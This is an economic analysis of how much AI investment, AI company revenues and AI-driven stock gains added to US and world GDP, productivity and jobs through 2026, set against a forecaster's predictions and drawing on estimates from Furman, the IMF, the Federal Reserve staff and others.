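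A rise in share prices doesn't add to GDP directly, because it isn't production. But shareholders tend to spend some of their gains, as Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute explains, and this raises consumption.

Using AI raises GDP if it lets people produce more per hour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, describe how the national accounts treat AI services. If someone buys a ChatGPT subscription for personal use, it counts as consumption. If a car manufacturer buys one, it is an input, like steel, and adds to GDP only if the company gets more or better output from it. Free use adds almost nothing to GDP, and more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay.

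### Furman's estimates

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how much the boom had added to US GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used a model of the economy that the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, use for their own forecasts. He started with spending on data centres and their equipment above the trend of 2015 to 2022. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it went on imports, with a share of about 90% for computers but only 10% for construction. The domestic part is therefore

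1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The full model also gives about 0.3%, after allowing for effects such as higher interest rates. With the stock market boom included, GDP was about 0.6% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the unemployment rate about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman left out any productivity gains from AI, which he called "debatable and not large".

These figures are for the level of GDP. The 0.6% built up over more than two years, so by Furman's estimate AI added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

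An effect of this size would be hard to notice in the published data. The US government first estimated that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the estimate to 4.3% in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That revision amounts to about 0.2% of GDP over a single quarter, or two-thirds of what Furman thinks data centres had added since 2024.

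The effect was even smaller in 2024, because the extra spending had only just begun. OpenAI's revenue that year was about 0.01% of US GDP, so "too small to detect" described the effect well.

### Why other estimates are higher

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The economics newsletter The Overshoot has also published estimates, as have Panday and Gruenwald of the financial data company S&P Global.

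| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan, quoted by Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | Growth from AI investment, without subtracting imports | 1.1 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Growth from technology investment, minus imports | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Panday and Gruenwald | Second quarter of 2025 | Level of GDP, compared with spending on the 2011–2022 trend | About 0.5% |
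| The Overshoot | Year to the first quarter of 2026 | Growth in five cloud companies' investment, as part of a 6% rise in dollar GDP | About 1 point |
| Slok | "Recent" growth, as of November 2026 | Growth from AI-related investment | About 1.3 points |
| Furman | Mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026 | Level of GDP from data centres alone | About 0.3% |

Imports explain much of the difference. Before subtracting them, Carpinelli and colleagues also found a contribution of more than one point in the first quarter of 2025. Slok's figure is very close to J.P. Morgan's, so it probably doesn't subtract imports either. Imports continued to offset investment in 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

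Estimates also differ in what they assume would have happened without AI. Furman calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% without information processing equipment and software, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. Furman had warned that growth would not really have been near zero without the boom, but people often quoted his figure as proof that AI was keeping the country out of recession. Data centres compete with other projects for money and builders, and the extra demand pushes up interest rates, making homes more expensive to build. Private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1% in 2026, though AI may not be the only reason.

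The lower estimates could be somewhat too low. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that official statistics may miss some purchases of AI servers and some of the profit that American companies earn on chips they design in the US but have made abroad. Even so, consumer spending contributed more to growth than technology investment did in each of the three quarters that Carpinelli and colleagues studied.

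### World growth in 2026

Kokotajlo's claim was about the whole world, and an imported server that adds nothing to US GDP still adds to the GDP of the countries that made it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they supply AI hardware, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026).

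The extra US spending on data centres is still small compared with the world economy. At 1.3% of US GDP, it is roughly $440 billion a year, or about a third of one percent of world output. It built up over about two years, so it accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points of world growth a year. Including data centres in other countries would raise that figure, while subtracting the projects that data centres displaced would lower it.

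In October 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, down from 3.5% in 2025, followed by 3.4% in 2027. The main reason for the slowdown was the war in the Middle East, which had closed the Strait of Hormuz to much of the world's oil trade. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the IMF's estimate that the closure lowered growth by a net 0.3 percentage points or so. Without it, growth would have been about 3.4%, still slightly below the 2025 rate.

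AI investment may well have kept growth from falling further. The IMF thinks it offset much of the damage from higher energy prices. The unchanged growth rate therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect, but Kokotajlo had predicted only that growth wouldn't have sped up.

The US figures look more dramatic, with growth rising from an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 to 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But growth had already reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025, and the IMF expected only 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

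Kokotajlo's comparison with the internet works for the world but less well for the United States. Smith (2026) notes in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that information technology, including the internet, produced a boom in US productivity in the 1990s. A technology can therefore matter a great deal to one country's economy without visibly changing world growth.

### Very large companies in an ordinary economy

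OpenAI's revenue was $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone. The two companies' combined revenue that quarter was equivalent to $108 billion a year, which is about 0.3% of US GDP and less than 0.1% of world GDP. Their direct contribution to GDP is smaller, because GDP counts only the value a company adds to what it buys from others, and both buy huge amounts of computing.

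Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. This raised about $81 billion and was the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the end of the first day the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above it.

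"Going crazy" fairly describes the wider market too. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") that the seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion in one day in July 2026.

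A soaring stock market can coexist with ordinary growth, because share prices depend on the profits that investors expect over many years, while GDP measures current production. Investors could also be wrong about those profits. In a conversation with Krugman (*bubbel trubbel*, 2026), the economist Jared Bernstein called the boom "probably a bubble", though he also expects AI to raise productivity significantly. If data centre spending and the AI stock gains both disappeared, US growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which would be noticeable but far from a recession.

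"Lucrative" is right if it refers to revenue, but OpenAI was still losing more than it earned.

### Has AI made people more productive?

US output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% overall. Furman told 冯 that AI may have contributed around 0.5 percentage points of that 14%. He thinks some companies have become less productive because they pay people to work out how to use AI and don't yet have results. In his view, most companies hardly use it, and perhaps a tenth have made large gains. He expects the others to catch up, which could raise productivity growth from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, but he doesn't expect the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

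Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He found that total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more equipment and work can't explain, didn't account for the gains of 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026. In March 2026, Imas took the opposite view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, because he thought a large upward revision to the official data showed the first signs of gains from AI.

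In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI could have caused it. This seems to be the strongest argument against giving AI much of the credit, since ChatGPT can't have caused a rise that began in 2019 or 2020. It doesn't rule out a small recent effect, and Furman's half a point would be easy to miss.

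*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of US executives that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. An employee who writes a report in half the time may not produce anything else that customers pay for in the time saved.

AI abilities can also improve enormously without much effect on GDP. Anthropic can't sell a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and most companies had barely started using the 2025 models when much better ones came out.

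### Jobs

Kokotajlo made a modest claim that AI would have automated some jobs by 2026, and the evidence fits it. Carollo and colleagues describe the labour-market effects as small and somewhat mixed, with some impact on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Furman also sees disruption among young workers, but not across the whole economy.

Mihov sees no substantial effect on employment and suspects that some technology companies blame AI for layoffs when they had hired too many people during the pandemic. He says AI has had the opposite effect in radiology, where it can read scans but hospitals want more radiologists than before, because each can now handle many more images.

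Total employment is a poor test of AI's effect on jobs. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, pointed out that the United States created almost no jobs in 2025, but its labour force hardly grew either. The boom also creates work, which may hide some of the jobs lost to AI. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reported that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide. But that estimate covers the impact over time and includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it eliminates.

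### Did Kokotajlo underestimate the economic effect?

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had slightly underestimated AI's spread, and gave as one example that he had predicted no GDP growth from AI in 2026. He was too hard on himself, because he had actually written that world growth hadn't accelerated. That was correct, but it was one of his safest predictions, since world growth rarely speeds up for long. A prediction of no growth from AI would have been wrong, because AI investment clearly added some.

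His admission makes more sense for the number of users and the size of the companies. He expected lucrative services, but nothing in the forecast suggests a company worth more than a trillion dollars that sells little besides access to AI models.

### Data still to come

The 4.3% figure for US growth in the third quarter is the second of three official estimates. The fourth quarter has no official figure yet, but a running estimate from late November was 2.9%, according to Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*. Evidence on productivity and jobs will take longer. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, before assistants such as Dots existed. Statisticians also often revise productivity figures years later.

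The IMF's 3.1% figure for world growth in 2026 is also a forecast, and the first full estimates for that year will appear in 2027. Growth would have to exceed the IMF's October forecast by more than 0.4 percentage points to be faster than in 2025.
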